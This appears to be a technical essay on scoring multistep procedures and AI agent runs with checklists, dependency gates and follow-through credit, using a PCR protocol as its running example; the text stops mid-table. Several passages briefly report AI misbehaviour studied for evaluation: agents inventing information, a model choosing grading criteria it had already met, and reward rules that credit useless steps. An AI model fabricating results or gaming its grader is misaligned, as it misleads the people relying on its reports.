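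Some of these rules need care when applied to procedures. A criterion that every sample answer meets doesn't help distinguish between the answers, but it may describe an essential step. Criteria can also be correlated because one step depends on another. An agent that never finds a booking will also fail to change it and to confirm the change, but these are three separate steps. Correlation alone doesn't show whether criteria depend on each other or duplicate each other, but a person can tell by reading them.

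### Adding the order to the checklist

The simplest way to catch the fatal reordering is to add the criterion "D comes before E". A more thorough version adds a criterion for each of the six arrows in the dependency graph. In the scores below, an order criterion counts as unmet if either of its steps is missing.

| Candidate | Steps only | Steps and "D before E" | Steps and all six arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
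| CABDEFG (works) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABCEDFG | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ACDEFG | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| ABCDEF | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

With the single extra criterion, only the working protocol gets full marks, so a grader that requires full marks classifies all four candidates correctly. But the criterion was chosen to fit the fault. Half of the 5,040 possible orders put D before E, and only four of those 2,520 work. If all six arrows are criteria, only the four valid orders get full marks. Adding all 18 pairs whose order is fixed is unnecessary and would count some mistakes more than once. For example, moving G to the front breaks one of the six arrows but six of the 18 pairs.

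Order criteria are therefore enough for a pass/fail decision about step order, provided that the graph is right and an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Requiring every criterion means that a single mistake by the judge can fail a correct answer. If the judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer will meet all 13 criteria only 51% of the time. The list also misses faults that don't change the named steps or their order, such as a power cut during the PCR.

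Partial credit is harder to fix. With all six arrows, the fatal reordering scores 0.92, the highest of the three failures, because it fails only one of the 13 criteria. Giving "D before E" as much weight as the other 12 criteria combined would cut that score to 0.50. But ACDEFG puts D before E, so its score would rise from 0.77 to 0.88, even though it never copies the DNA. Avoiding this requires gating, which withholds credit for a step when its prerequisite is missing. With gating, the criteria can no longer be treated as independent.

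### What checklists do well

Grading with a checklist is cheap once the checklist is written. Starace and colleagues found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade one replication attempt, while a model did it for about $66, or $10 in the Code-Dev version. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the replicated paper's authors, so a rubric on that scale makes sense only if it will grade many attempts.

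Checklists are also easy to audit. A reviewer who doubts one judgment, such as whether the answer mentions loading dye, can check it without regrading the whole protocol. Rao and Callison-Burch make their judge give a reason for every verdict, which helps a reviewer find the evidence. They caution that the model may produce these reasons after the fact, so they don't replace human review.

The individual marks show which steps an answer missed, even when the totals are equal. ACDEFG and ABCDEF both score 0.86, but the first has a cross beside the thermal cycler and the second has one beside imaging, so a technician knows which step to go back to. A laboratory can also use the step checklist to reject incomplete protocols before paying an expert to read the rest. The expert would still have to check the order of the steps in those protocols, since ABCEDFG would get full marks even with D and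 E swapped.

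## Withholding credit when a prerequisite is missing

Flat scoring gives ACDEFG 0.86, although four of its six steps are performed on a sample in which nothing has been copied. Gating reduces or removes the credit for those four steps. Published rules differ in how much credit they remove and how far down the dependency graph the loss spreads.

### All prerequisites or nothing

The strictest rule gives a step credit only if every step it depends on is also right. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents that answer 102 research questions by following long chains of evidence. One question starts with a photograph of an iPhone and leads through its titanium frame, a spy plane and a museum to a word on somebody's shirt. An agent that mistakes the phone for a Samsung gets every later link wrong. Each question has a hidden checklist of intermediate conclusions,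 12.1 on average, and a dependency graph linking them.

The credit s(v) for a conclusion v is

s(v) = a(v) × (product of s(u) over every arrow u → v)

The value a(v) is 1 if the response states the conclusion correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If a conclusion has no prerequisites, s(v) = a(v). The Dependency-Aware Checklist Score (DACS) is the average of s(v) over the checklist. Since each s(u) already depends on u's own prerequisites, one missing conclusion removes credit from every conclusion that depends on it, directly or indirectly, while separate branches keep theirs. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when DevAI, a benchmark of AI development tasks, reported the share of requirements met both with and without taking dependencies into account.

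In the PCR example, ACDEFG gets credit only for A and C, because D, E, F and G all depend on the missing step B. Its score falls to 2 out of 7, or 0.29. ABCDEF keeps its score of 0.86, because nothing depends on the step it omits, imaging the gel. The gate therefore gives the two omissions different scores without anyone having to choose weights.

The fatal reordering, ABCEDFG, still scores 1.00, because all seven steps are present. To catch it, the rule needs a second condition, that the prerequisite comes earlier:

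s(v) = a(v) × (product of s(u) × [pos(u) < pos(v)] over every arrow u → v)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 if it is false.

| Candidate | Flat | Gate on presence | Gate on presence and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CABDEFG (works) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABCEDFG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| ACDEFG | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ABCDEF | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With the order condition, E loses its credit because D comes after it, and F and G lose theirs because they depend on E. D keeps its credit because the PCR had finished by then, even though nobody loads the dyed sample. Only the working protocol now gets full marks, and the three failures rank roughly by how much work it would take to fix them.

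DACS and the four other published rules described below lack the order condition. They grade finished code, final files, written answers and proofs, where it matters whether a prerequisite holds but usually not when the author dealt with it. Anyone who uses one of these rules for laboratory protocols or agent trajectories has to add the comparison of step positions.

### Steps that are only partly done

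A part of a code change may pass some of its tests and fail others, so it needs a score between 0 and 1. The WEAVE benchmark of multi-part coding tasks handles this with a rule that Li and colleagues call Graph Credit. Each part first gets a local score ℓ(v), the share of its own tests that pass. Its credit is then

c(v) = the smallest of ℓ(v) and c(u) over every arrow u → v

and the task's score is the average of c(v) over the parts. When every part either passes completely or fails completely, this gives the same result as DACS. The two rules differ on partial success. Suppose four parts form a chain and each passes 90% of its tests. Multiplying along the chain would give credits of 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, so the last part would pay for four small shortfalls. Taking the minimum leaves all four at 0.90.

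One of their examples has four parts in a chain: add a column to a database, make it available to the program, include it in the data the program sends out, and check it in a web form. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the last two parts and skipped the first two. Seven of the 12 tests still passed because the later tests used a stand-in for the database. The flat score was therefore 58.3%, while Graph Credit was zero. Zero is correct as a measure of whether the feature works, but it is harsh on the two completed parts, which might be correct once the column exists.

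Li and colleagues also tried a gentler rule, which caps a part's credit at the average credit of its prerequisites instead of the lowest. In the PCR example, a well-made gel can then compensate for a missing PCR. Loading the gel (E) needs both C, which has a credit of 1, and D, which has 0, so E gets 0.5. F and G then also get 0.5, and ACDEFG scores 0.50.

A grader's author could easily overlook that Graph Credit leaves out any part without tests of its own, along with the arrows into and out of that part. If the PCR rubric had no criterion for running the thermal cycler, the path from A to D would disappear, nothing would withhold credit for D, and ACDEFG would score 1.00. Before dropping an unmeasured step, the author should draw new arrows from its prerequisites to the steps that need it. This preserves the rest of the chain, but only a criterion for the unmeasured step can show that it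 is missing.

### Essential steps and capped grades

Some steps matter because the result is useless without them, whether or not anything comes later. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, a system that generates office tasks for training agents, add a rule for these. They multiply credit over prerequisites in the same way as DACS, and they also sort the criteria into weighted groups, some of which contain essential criteria. The score for a group is

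group score = (average credit in the group) × (product of the credits of its essential criteria)

so one failed essential criterion reduces the whole group to zero. The total is the weighted average of the groups. A criterion that requires a change doesn't count if the files already met it before the agent began, which prevents the agent from earning credit for somebody else's work.

Suppose the PCR rubric has two groups of equal weight: copying the DNA (A and B, with B essential) and making it visible (C to G, with G essential). ACDEFG would score 0 because it fails both groups. ABCDEF would score 0.50, instead of 0.86 under the plain gate. The score of 0.50 suits a laboratory that needs a result, while 0.86 suits a developer tracking a model's progress.

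Hao and colleagues use this score only for diagnosis. They select a run for training only if the agent meets every mandatory criterion. They count one run as incomplete even though it met 41 of 44 criteria. That run planned a network of vehicle chargers, and one site still needed 612 kWh but had only 462 kWh of planned capacity.

A grader can also cap a dependent step instead of reducing it to zero. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, do this for mathematical proofs. A language model grades each claim in a proof from 0 to 4, and the program then applies these limits:

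| Grade of a prerequisite | Highest grade for a claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |

A well-argued claim that depends on an unproved one can therefore earn half marks, and so can a claim that depends on the well-argued one. If every PCR step gets 4 when present and 0 when absent, ACDEFG scores 0.57.

Miao and colleagues judge separately whether the proof is complete, because a valid proof may not use all of the listed claims. Their system averaged 75.16 out of 100 on 51 tasks but completely proved only 20 of the theorems. A gated score assumes that the proof follows the route in the graph, so a grader that must accept other routes needs either a separate judgment of completeness or a graph for each route.

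### Reducing credit without removing it

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEAR, which reduces credit by an amount that depends on the type of arrow. The grader first gives each criterion a local score p(v) between 0 and 1. The adjusted credit is

q(v) = p(v) × (product of [q(u) + (1 − q(u)) × λ] over every arrow u → v)

The retention factor λ is the share of credit kept when the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the first criterion determines whether the second applies at all. For example, a warning may be needed only if an answer gives medical advice. Setting λ to 1 gives the flat score, and setting it to 0 with yes-or-no judgments gives the all-or-nothing gate.

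The formula has a weakness on long chains. The figures below are a fresh calculation from the formula, not results from the paper. In ACDEFG, let every arrow be a strong prerequisite:

- D depends on the missing B, so its credit is 0.20.
- E depends on C, which is fine, and on D, so its credit is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36.
- F depends on E, so its credit is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.49.
- G depends on F, so its credit is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.20 = 0.59.

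The total, including full credit for A and C, is 3.64 out of 7, or 0.52. Imaging an empty gel earns almost three times as much as adding dye to the failed sample, although neither helps. In general, a step k arrows below the missing one receives

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

which approaches full credit as k grows. A chain of 30 steps without its first step would score 0.83. The reason is that the formula treats a credit of 0.20 as a 20% chance that the step is sound, then gives the next step full credit in that case and a further 20% in the others. This makes sense if each step has some chance of working without the one before it. It doesn't make sense for a PCR that never ran.

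Setting λ to 0 for physical prerequisites removes the problem, but it creates a hard gate. Another solution is to multiply each step's own score by λ once for every failed step upstream, however far away. D, E, F and G would then each get 0.20, and ACDEFG would score 0.40. The cap in PACE also avoids this weakness, because if one claim gets a grade of 2, the next can get at most 2.

### How far flat and gated scores differ

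Li and colleagues tested eight models on WEAVE's 300 tasks, running each model in two agent programs for a total of 16 configurations. The flat share of tests passed exceeded Graph Credit by an average of 10.5 points, ranging from 7.2 to 16.8. The gap was more than 15 points in 23% of individual runs and more than 30 points in 8%.

To check whether the graphs mattered, the researchers shuffled the parts within each graph ten times and recalculated the scores. The average gap fell to 1.6 points. If the original arrows had been arbitrary, shuffling would have made little difference.

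But the fall is suspiciously large. When one part at a random position in an unbroken chain fails, half of the other parts come after it on average, so shuffling can at most halve the gap. About 44% of the tasks are chains. Leaving out untested parts may have broken some chains, which would explain some of the fall but probably not all of it.

The main results contain a clearer inconsistency. A task counts as resolved only if all its tests pass, so every resolved task has a flat score and a Graph Credit of 100%. The average of either score over all tasks therefore can't be lower than the percentage resolved. Yet the average flat score is lower than that percentage in five of the 16 configurations, and the average Graph Credit is lower in nine. In one of the agent programs, GLM-5.1 resolved 28.7% of tasks but had a flat score of 24.1% and a Graph Credit of 14.5%. Pooling the tests from all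 tasks could produce such a flat score, because tasks with more tests would have more weight, but Li and colleagues describe their figures as averages over tasks and don't explain the discrepancy. The database example shows that unsupported credit exists, but the 10.5-point average needs checking against the raw data before anyone relies on it.

Guo and colleagues found smaller gaps. They report four scores for each of 25 systems: the share of final answers that were right, the share of responses with the right answer and every listed conclusion, the flat checklist score, and DACS. Four of the systems show how the scores can separate:

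| System | Right answer | Right answer and every conclusion | Flat checklist | DACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 34.3% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 34.3% | 15.7% | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4% | 27.5% | 69.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.7% | 9.8% | 46.7% | 37.8% |

The flat checklist score exceeded DACS by 0.3 to 8.9 points. One likely reason the gap is modest is that an agent that gets the wrong phone usually gets the wrong aircraft and museum too, which already lowers the flat score. Gating matters more when later work can look right on its own, such as code that passes its tests on a stand-in database or a gel loaded and run perfectly with a useless sample.

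The gate can still change a ranking. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest flat score, 74.4%, and came fourth on DACS with 68.6%. But the top four DACS scores were within two points of each other, and with only 102 questions, those differences could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the first two columns has a different cause. OpenAI's o3 answered 34.3% of the questions correctly, but more than half of those responses omitted at least one required conclusion or got one wrong. Because the grader sees only what the response states, an agent that works out an early conclusion but doesn't write it down loses credit for everything that depends on it. A gated score therefore penalizes brevity much more than a flat one does. A fair test should tell the agent to state its intermediate findings.

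### Training a model on gated scores

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a scoring rule gives credit for useless steps, the model may learn to produce them. Two of the projects compared gated and flat scores as training rewards, and their results differed.

Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on WEAVE tasks. Half of their reward was Graph Credit, and the rest combined a bonus for solving the whole task, the flat score and a penalty for breaking tests that had passed before. These are the results for the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters:

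| Reward | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 9.0% |
| Whole task solved or not | 9.7% |
| Flat score | 10.7% |
| Combined reward without Graph Credit | 11.0% |
| Combined reward | 12.7% |

The all-or-nothing reward helped least because most attempts earned nothing, so the model had little to learn from. Adding Graph Credit to the other components raised the result by 1.7 points, or about five tasks out of 300. The combined reward was also used with a schedule that began with simple graphs, and it reached 11.7% without that schedule. It is unclear whether the flat reward had the same schedule. The larger model improved by a similar amount, 2.6 points over the flat reward, which makes chance a less likely explanation, so the evidence for Graph Credit as a training reward is encouraging but still limited.

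Lv and colleagues compared flat scores, a hard gate and their soft gate on open-ended medical, writing and legal tasks. They trained two 2024 models three times with each rule and had a larger model score the results against each benchmark's rubric.

| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft gate | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate produced worse models than no gate, while the soft gate improved both models by at least six points. Separate evaluators, including GPT-4.1 for the medical tasks, ranked the three rules in the same order. In blind comparisons, people preferred the soft gate's answers to the flat rule's 72.9% of the time, excluding ties.

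The improvement depended on correct prerequisite arrows. On the medical tasks, the flat rule scored 56.7 and the soft gate scored 62.9, but a soft gate with randomly rewired arrows scored only 55.8.

Lv and colleagues attribute the hard gate's poor result to noisy judgments, and their diagnostics support this. People labelled 300 cases by whether the prerequisite really held. Where it did, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit the dependent criterion deserved, and the soft gate kept 65%. On a larger set labelled by the automatic judge, the hard gate kept 19% and the soft gate 27%, so even the soft gate may discard a lot of deserved credit.

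The two projects reached different conclusions about hard gates, possibly because their judgments came from different sources. WEAVE's judgments came from running tests, and its reward included ungated components that still gave a signal when the gate closed. In the other study, a language model with 8 billion parameters made the judgments, and the gated score was the whole reward.

Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it, then adding up the results as usual. Averaged over both models, this method scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original flat rubric and 73.3 for the soft gate, so it achieved more than half of the soft gate's improvement. In the PCR example, "loads the gel" would become "loads the gel with PCR product that has already been mixed with dye". A judge who reads that criterion carefully will also catch the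 fatal reordering, which the published gates miss.

### How a gate multiplies the judge's mistakes

With flat scoring, a wrong verdict on one PCR step changes the total by one seventh. With a gate, the effect depends on where the step is. If the judge fails to recognise step A in a flawless protocol, perhaps because the author described it in unusual words, every step except C loses its credit and the score drops from 1.00 to 0.14. The same mistake about G lowers the score by 0.14. False accepts can raise the score in a similar way. If a judge wrongly believes that ACDEFG includes the thermal cycler, the protocol's flat score rises from 0.86 to 1.00, but its gated score rises from 0.29 to 1.00.

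Small error rates therefore add up along a chain. Suppose that a ten-step chain is entirely correct and the judge wrongly rejects each step 5% of the time, independently of the others. Step k keeps its credit only if the judge accepts it and all the steps before it, which has a probability of 0.95ᵏ. The expected score is

(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ÷ 10 = 0.76

compared with 0.95 for a flat score. For a 30-step chain, the expected gated score is only 0.50.

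The softer rules deduct less from a flawless chain when the judge makes mistakes, but they also give more credit to a chain that is missing a prerequisite. In the next table, the first column of scores gives the expected score for the flawless ten-step chain with this judge. The second gives the score for the same chain with its first step missing and a judge who makes no mistakes.

| Rule | Flawless chain, 5% false rejects | First step missing, perfect judge |
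|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hard gate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Soft gate, λ = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Cap at half credit, as in PACE | 0.86 | 0.45 |

The hard gate still separates the good chain from the bad one by the widest margin on average. However, one flawless answer in 20 would score zero because the grader wrongly marked the first step as missing, and its score would look the same as that of an answer that really lacked the step. This may be tolerable for a benchmark that averages over hundreds of answers, since it affects every system, although it may affect systems with longer or more unusual answers more. It is much worse for a grader that decides whether one particular protocol goes ahead.

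Judge errors affect scores about as much under the cap as under the soft gate, but the cap penalizes a missing step more heavily, so it looks like the better compromise for long chains. This conclusion comes from a calculation on a simple chain, and nobody seems to have compared the two rules on real outputs.

Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each step also reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises the expected hard-gated score from 0.76 to 0.96. But verdicts from the same model aren't independent, because a model that misreads a step once will often misread it again. It is better to use different models or have a person check the early steps.

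Mistakes in the graph can distort scores just as much. If an annotator adds the needless arrow B → C, the gate on presence and order gives the harmless reordering CABDEFG 0.43, lower than the 0.57 for ABCEDFG, which doesn't work. A gate on presence alone would still give CABDEFG full marks, since every step is there. When people checked 180 of the arrows a language model had drawn for Lv and colleagues, they accepted 91.7%, so about one in 12 was wrong. They didn't check for missing arrows.

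### When to use a gate

A gate on presence adds nothing to a pass/fail decision. Its score is 1.00 only when every step is present, and a flat checklist that requires full marks already tests for that. The order condition adds something, but so do the six order criteria from the checklist method. A gate is useful when partial credit matters, usually for comparing imperfect answers or training a model.

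A hard gate, which gives a step no credit when its prerequisite is missing, is worth using when three conditions hold. First, later steps can look right without the earlier ones; otherwise, a score that ignores prerequisites would fall anyway. Second, the verdicts come from tests or from a judge with a very low error rate on the early steps. Third, someone has reviewed which steps are marked as prerequisites for others. Multi-part code changes with good tests often meet these conditions. A 30-step protocol with a language model as judge and an automatically generated prerequisite graph usually doesn't, and capping the score or rewriting the criteria would be safer there.

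Whichever rule a grader uses, it can calculate the flat score from the same verdicts with almost no extra work and report it beside the gated one. A large difference between the two usually comes from one or two failed steps near the start of the graph. A person can reread those steps in a minute and find out whether the author left something out or the judge made a mistake.

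## Scoring the steps that follow a mistake

A hard gate gives ACDEFG 0.29 however well it describes the steps after the missing thermal cycler run. A protocol that omits the same step, describes gel loading incorrectly and leaves out imaging also gets 0.29, so a developer can't use the score to find out whether a model can run a gel. Flat scoring separates the two protocols, but it gives the first one 0.86, even though a laboratory that followed it would get an image of an empty lane.

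The later steps are useless in this protocol but are still evidence of skill, so the credit they deserve depends on the purpose of the score. Mathematics examiners want to know what a candidate can do, and they have detailed rules for marking work after an error.

### How examiners give follow-through credit

Follow-through credit is given for a step done correctly using a wrong result from an earlier step. Suppose a technician must prepare PCR mix for eight samples and two controls, with 25 µL per tube and buffer making up a tenth of the mix. The correct answers are 10 tubes, 250 µL of mix and 25 µL of buffer, each worth one mark.

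| Technician | Tubes | Mix | Buffer | Marks from the answer key | Marks with follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets one control | 9 | 225 µL | 22.5 µL | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Misplaces a decimal point | 10 | 250 µL | 2.5 µL | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Each technician made one mistake, so follow-through gives them the same mark. If they were marked against the answer key alone, the first technician would seem unable to multiply. But the two mixes aren't equally useful. The first fills nine tubes properly and leaves none for the tenth, while the second gives every tube a tenth of the buffer it needs, so all ten reactions may fail.

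Exam boards control this credit by dividing marks into types. Pearson (2024), which sets A-level mathematics papers in England, awards method marks for knowing a method and attempting to apply it. The scheme is generous overall, but accuracy marks are available only to candidates who have earned the relevant method marks, and a "dependent" method mark also requires an earlier mark.

Another English board, AQA, allows follow-through only for marks labelled "ft" (*Notes and guidance*, 2024). One student expands 2(8d – 3) as 16d – 5 instead of 16d – 6, then correctly solves the resulting equation. The student gets no mark for the answer because that mark isn't labelled "ft". Even where the label appears, a student can't reach full marks through follow-through unless the question has separate parts.

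A correct later step can also earn the dependent mark for an earlier one. If a student writes the correct second equation, AQA awards the mark for the first, even if the student never wrote it down. Applying this rule to gated scores could reduce the penalty for brevity. An agent that names the right museum at the end of a chain of clues has probably identified the right aircraft along the way. The inference is much weaker for a written protocol, since an author can write "load the dyed PCR product" without having mentioned the thermal cycler.

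### Where follow-through stops

An error can make the rest of a question easier. Markers who use Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026) must mark everything after an error, but they award marks only if the remaining work is about as difficult as in the expected solution. One four-mark question asks candidates to solve

log₂ x + log₂ (x + 2) = 3

The correct method gives x(x + 2) = 2³ = 8, so x = 2. A candidate who thinks that 2³ is 6 still has to solve a quadratic equation, and gets three marks for solving it correctly. Another candidate who crosses out the logarithms and solves x(x + 2) = 3 also solves a quadratic, but gets only one mark because the equation didn't come from the rules that the question was testing.

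The International Baccalaureate's *Markscheme November 2025 Mathematics* (2025) allows full follow-through from one part of a question to the next. Within a part, a candidate who has made an error can still earn method marks for work that uses the error, but no further accuracy marks. Examiners also withhold the mark for an impossible final answer, such as a probability greater than 1, since the candidate should have noticed it was wrong.

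The rule about impossible answers is useful for laboratory work. A technician who reports a negative result despite a failed positive control has made a second mistake and shouldn't get follow-through credit for it.

Automatic graders of mathematical proofs use similar limits. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that writes proofs for olympiad problems. Under one of the paper's grading prompts, when a step may be true but lacks a proper justification, the grader notes the gap, assumes the step is true and checks the rest. When a step is false, the grader treats that line of reasoning as invalid. Some of the paper's rubrics also limit the credit for what follows a gap. In one geometry problem, a proof that assumes the key claim can earn at most 3 of 7 points, even if everything built on the claim is correct.

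In the same project's human evaluations, scores depended heavily on the type of error. One model-written proof scored 5 out of 7 although it contained 26/20, clearly a slip for 19/20, and left a claim unproved. Another made good early progress but then relied on a false identity for the rest of the argument, and scored 1.

### Supplying the correct earlier result

A "show that" exam question states the result candidates have to derive, so those who can't derive it can still use it in the next part. The International Baccalaureate gives no follow-through marks to candidates who ignore the stated result and continue from their own wrong one.

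A benchmark can do the same by giving the model correct versions of the steps before the one being tested. SciCode, a 2024 benchmark that divides scientific programming problems into smaller ones, lets a model build on either its own earlier code or a correct solution. With the correct solution, an early bug can't affect later scores, and the grader doesn't have to decide what counts as a reasonable continuation of a wrong result.

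For ACDEFG, the equivalent would be to give the writer a tube in which the DNA has already been copied. If the writer then adds dye, loads the gel, runs it and images it correctly, all four steps pass. The method works less well for ABCEDFG, where the mistake was to load the gel before adding the dye. If the writer were given a sample that already contained dye, the test would no longer check for that mistake. Each restart has to leave the writer responsible for checking the prerequisites of the next step.

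High scores on separate steps don't guarantee a working procedure either. An author who gets each of seven steps right 95% of the time when starting from correct material will complete all seven only 70% of the time if the errors are independent. The drop was larger in SWE-Milestone, the benchmark in which models build on their own earlier code, though differences between the tasks may explain some of the drop.

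Restarting also requires a correct intermediate result for every step and an author who is available to continue. If the protocol is already written, the grader can only judge whether each later step would have been right if the earlier ones had worked.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

In Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, researchers at Microsoft and the company Browserbase present the Universal Verifier. It uses language models to score agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Each run gets two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

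process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome score is a yes or no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The two scores differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. For example, an agent might find the right product, reach a login page for which it has no password, and report the problem. It gets full process credit but fails on outcome. If it instead delivers a correct result from another source, it succeeds on both scores.

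Rosset and colleagues call such obstacles uncontrollable failures. They include sold-out products, closed businesses and the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Controllable failures, such as choosing the wrong product, skipping a required step, inventing information or giving up after one attempt, do reduce the process score. In the PCR example, a power cut during the thermal cycler run would be uncontrollable, so a technician who noticed and reported it would keep full process credit even though the run produced no result.

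The verifier judges each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point, so that one error doesn't lower several scores. One task asked for the net worth of the person with the longest last name among the members of two boy bands. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for choosing the wrong person but received follow-through credit for looking up his net worth, though the outcome still counts as a failure.

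### Faults in the rubric itself

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. An early problem was that language models invented requirements. In one task, an agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the invented criteria, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

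Other criteria apply only in some circumstances, as the loading dye does in the PCR example. In one task, a user asked an agent to find the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to say if no flight was available. The price criterion applies only if a suitable flight exists. There was one, and the agent scored 10 out of 13 because it earned only one of the four points for reporting the price. If there had been no flight, the verifier would have removed those four points from the total, and the same work on the other criteria would have scored 9 out of 9.

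The verifier writes its rubric before it sees the run. When one request to the model covered both writing and scoring, the model tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Some faults are impossible to predict, so a separate check looks for harmful extras, such as an item the agent added to the cart when the user had only asked to compare delivery times. These extras usually make the outcome a failure but reduce the process score only in proportion to their severity.

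To find evidence, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It also scores the rubric with and without the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can reveal that the agent made something up. This process is thorough but slow, and a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 language model requests.

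### How far to trust the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs that people had labelled for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs and outside annotators labelled another 106, with at least two people judging each run. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. The table compares the verifier's outcome judgments with those of two earlier systems, WebVoyager and WebJudge. The first figure in each pair is for the in-house set and the second is for the outside set.

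| Verifier | Language model | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier's false accept rate was between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 45% for the original WebVoyager and 22% for the original WebJudge. Much of this improvement came from the newer language model, which alone reduced WebVoyager's rate by 35 points on the in-house runs, out of a total difference of 44. But that upgrade also made WebVoyager reject many more successful runs, while the Universal Verifier rejected fewer of them and still had a lower false accept rate. The 1% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers had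 used the same 140 runs to improve their design.

The results on the outside set need more caution. Annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and judged again. The table uses their second judgments. Against the first judgments, the verifier's false accept rate was still low, at 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that people had considered successful. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was only 0.39, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57. So for outcomes on this set, Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other holds only after the people have read its reasoning.

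The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. At least some of these changes were corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to pass the run until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same search results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects.

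A pass from this verifier is therefore good evidence that the run succeeded, at least for agents like Fara-7B. A rejection is weaker evidence of failure, so someone should review rejected runs before concluding that an agent can't do a task.

The outside annotators agreed less on whether the process was good (0.45) than on whether the task was done (0.57). The two scores can also differ widely for the same agent. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of runs and on outcome in 39.9%. Obstacles on websites explain some of the difference. Follow-through credit may explain more, because one wrong choice loses points on only a single criterion and can leave the process score above the pass mark of 0.8.

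### Scoring by the first error

A grader can avoid judging the later steps altogether by measuring how far the run got before anything went wrong. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, do this for agents that call software tools. A program replays the calls in order and checks that each tool exists, that its inputs are valid and available, that its prerequisites hold, and that the system accepts the call. It needs no language model and no reference sequence. For a run of T calls, the main measures are:

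- First-error depth: the position of the first call that fails, or T + 1 if none does.
- Normalised depth: (first-error depth − 1) ÷ T, which is the share of the run completed before the first failure.
- Executable share: the proportion of runs in which every call works.
- Recovery rate: the proportion of runs with a failed call that still complete the task.

Nothing at a laboratory bench prevents someone from carrying out a bad step, such as loading an undyed sample, which then floats out of the well. So to use these measures on the PCR example, the grader has to count a step as failed when the dependency graph shows an unmet prerequisite. In ABCEDFG, the fourth step fails, so the normalised depth is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. In ACDEFG, the third of six steps fails, which gives 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. CABDEFG and ABCDEF have no failed step, so both score 1.00.

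ABCDEF gets full marks because stopping early isn't an error under this definition. An answer containing only "mix the PCR reaction" would also score 1.00. Dividing by the seven steps the procedure needs, instead of the number of steps in the answer, would reduce ABCDEF's score to 0.86.

The position of unrelated steps also affects the score. ADCEFG omits the same step as ACDEFG but lists casting the gel after adding the dye. The first failure now comes at the second step, and the normalised depth drops from 0.33 to 0.17, although the two protocols are equally useless and equally easy to fix.

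### Recovering from an error

Agents can often correct a failed call, but a score that stops at the first error ignores the correction. In one example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number instead of the internal identifier the system needs. The system rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. Its normalised depth is zero because the first call failed, even though it did what the user wanted.

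The study covered 564 tasks, three language models and four ways of organising the agent. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks that require several function calls:

| Method | Final success | Runs executable throughout | Normalised depth | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without a separate plan | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 (of 61 runs) |
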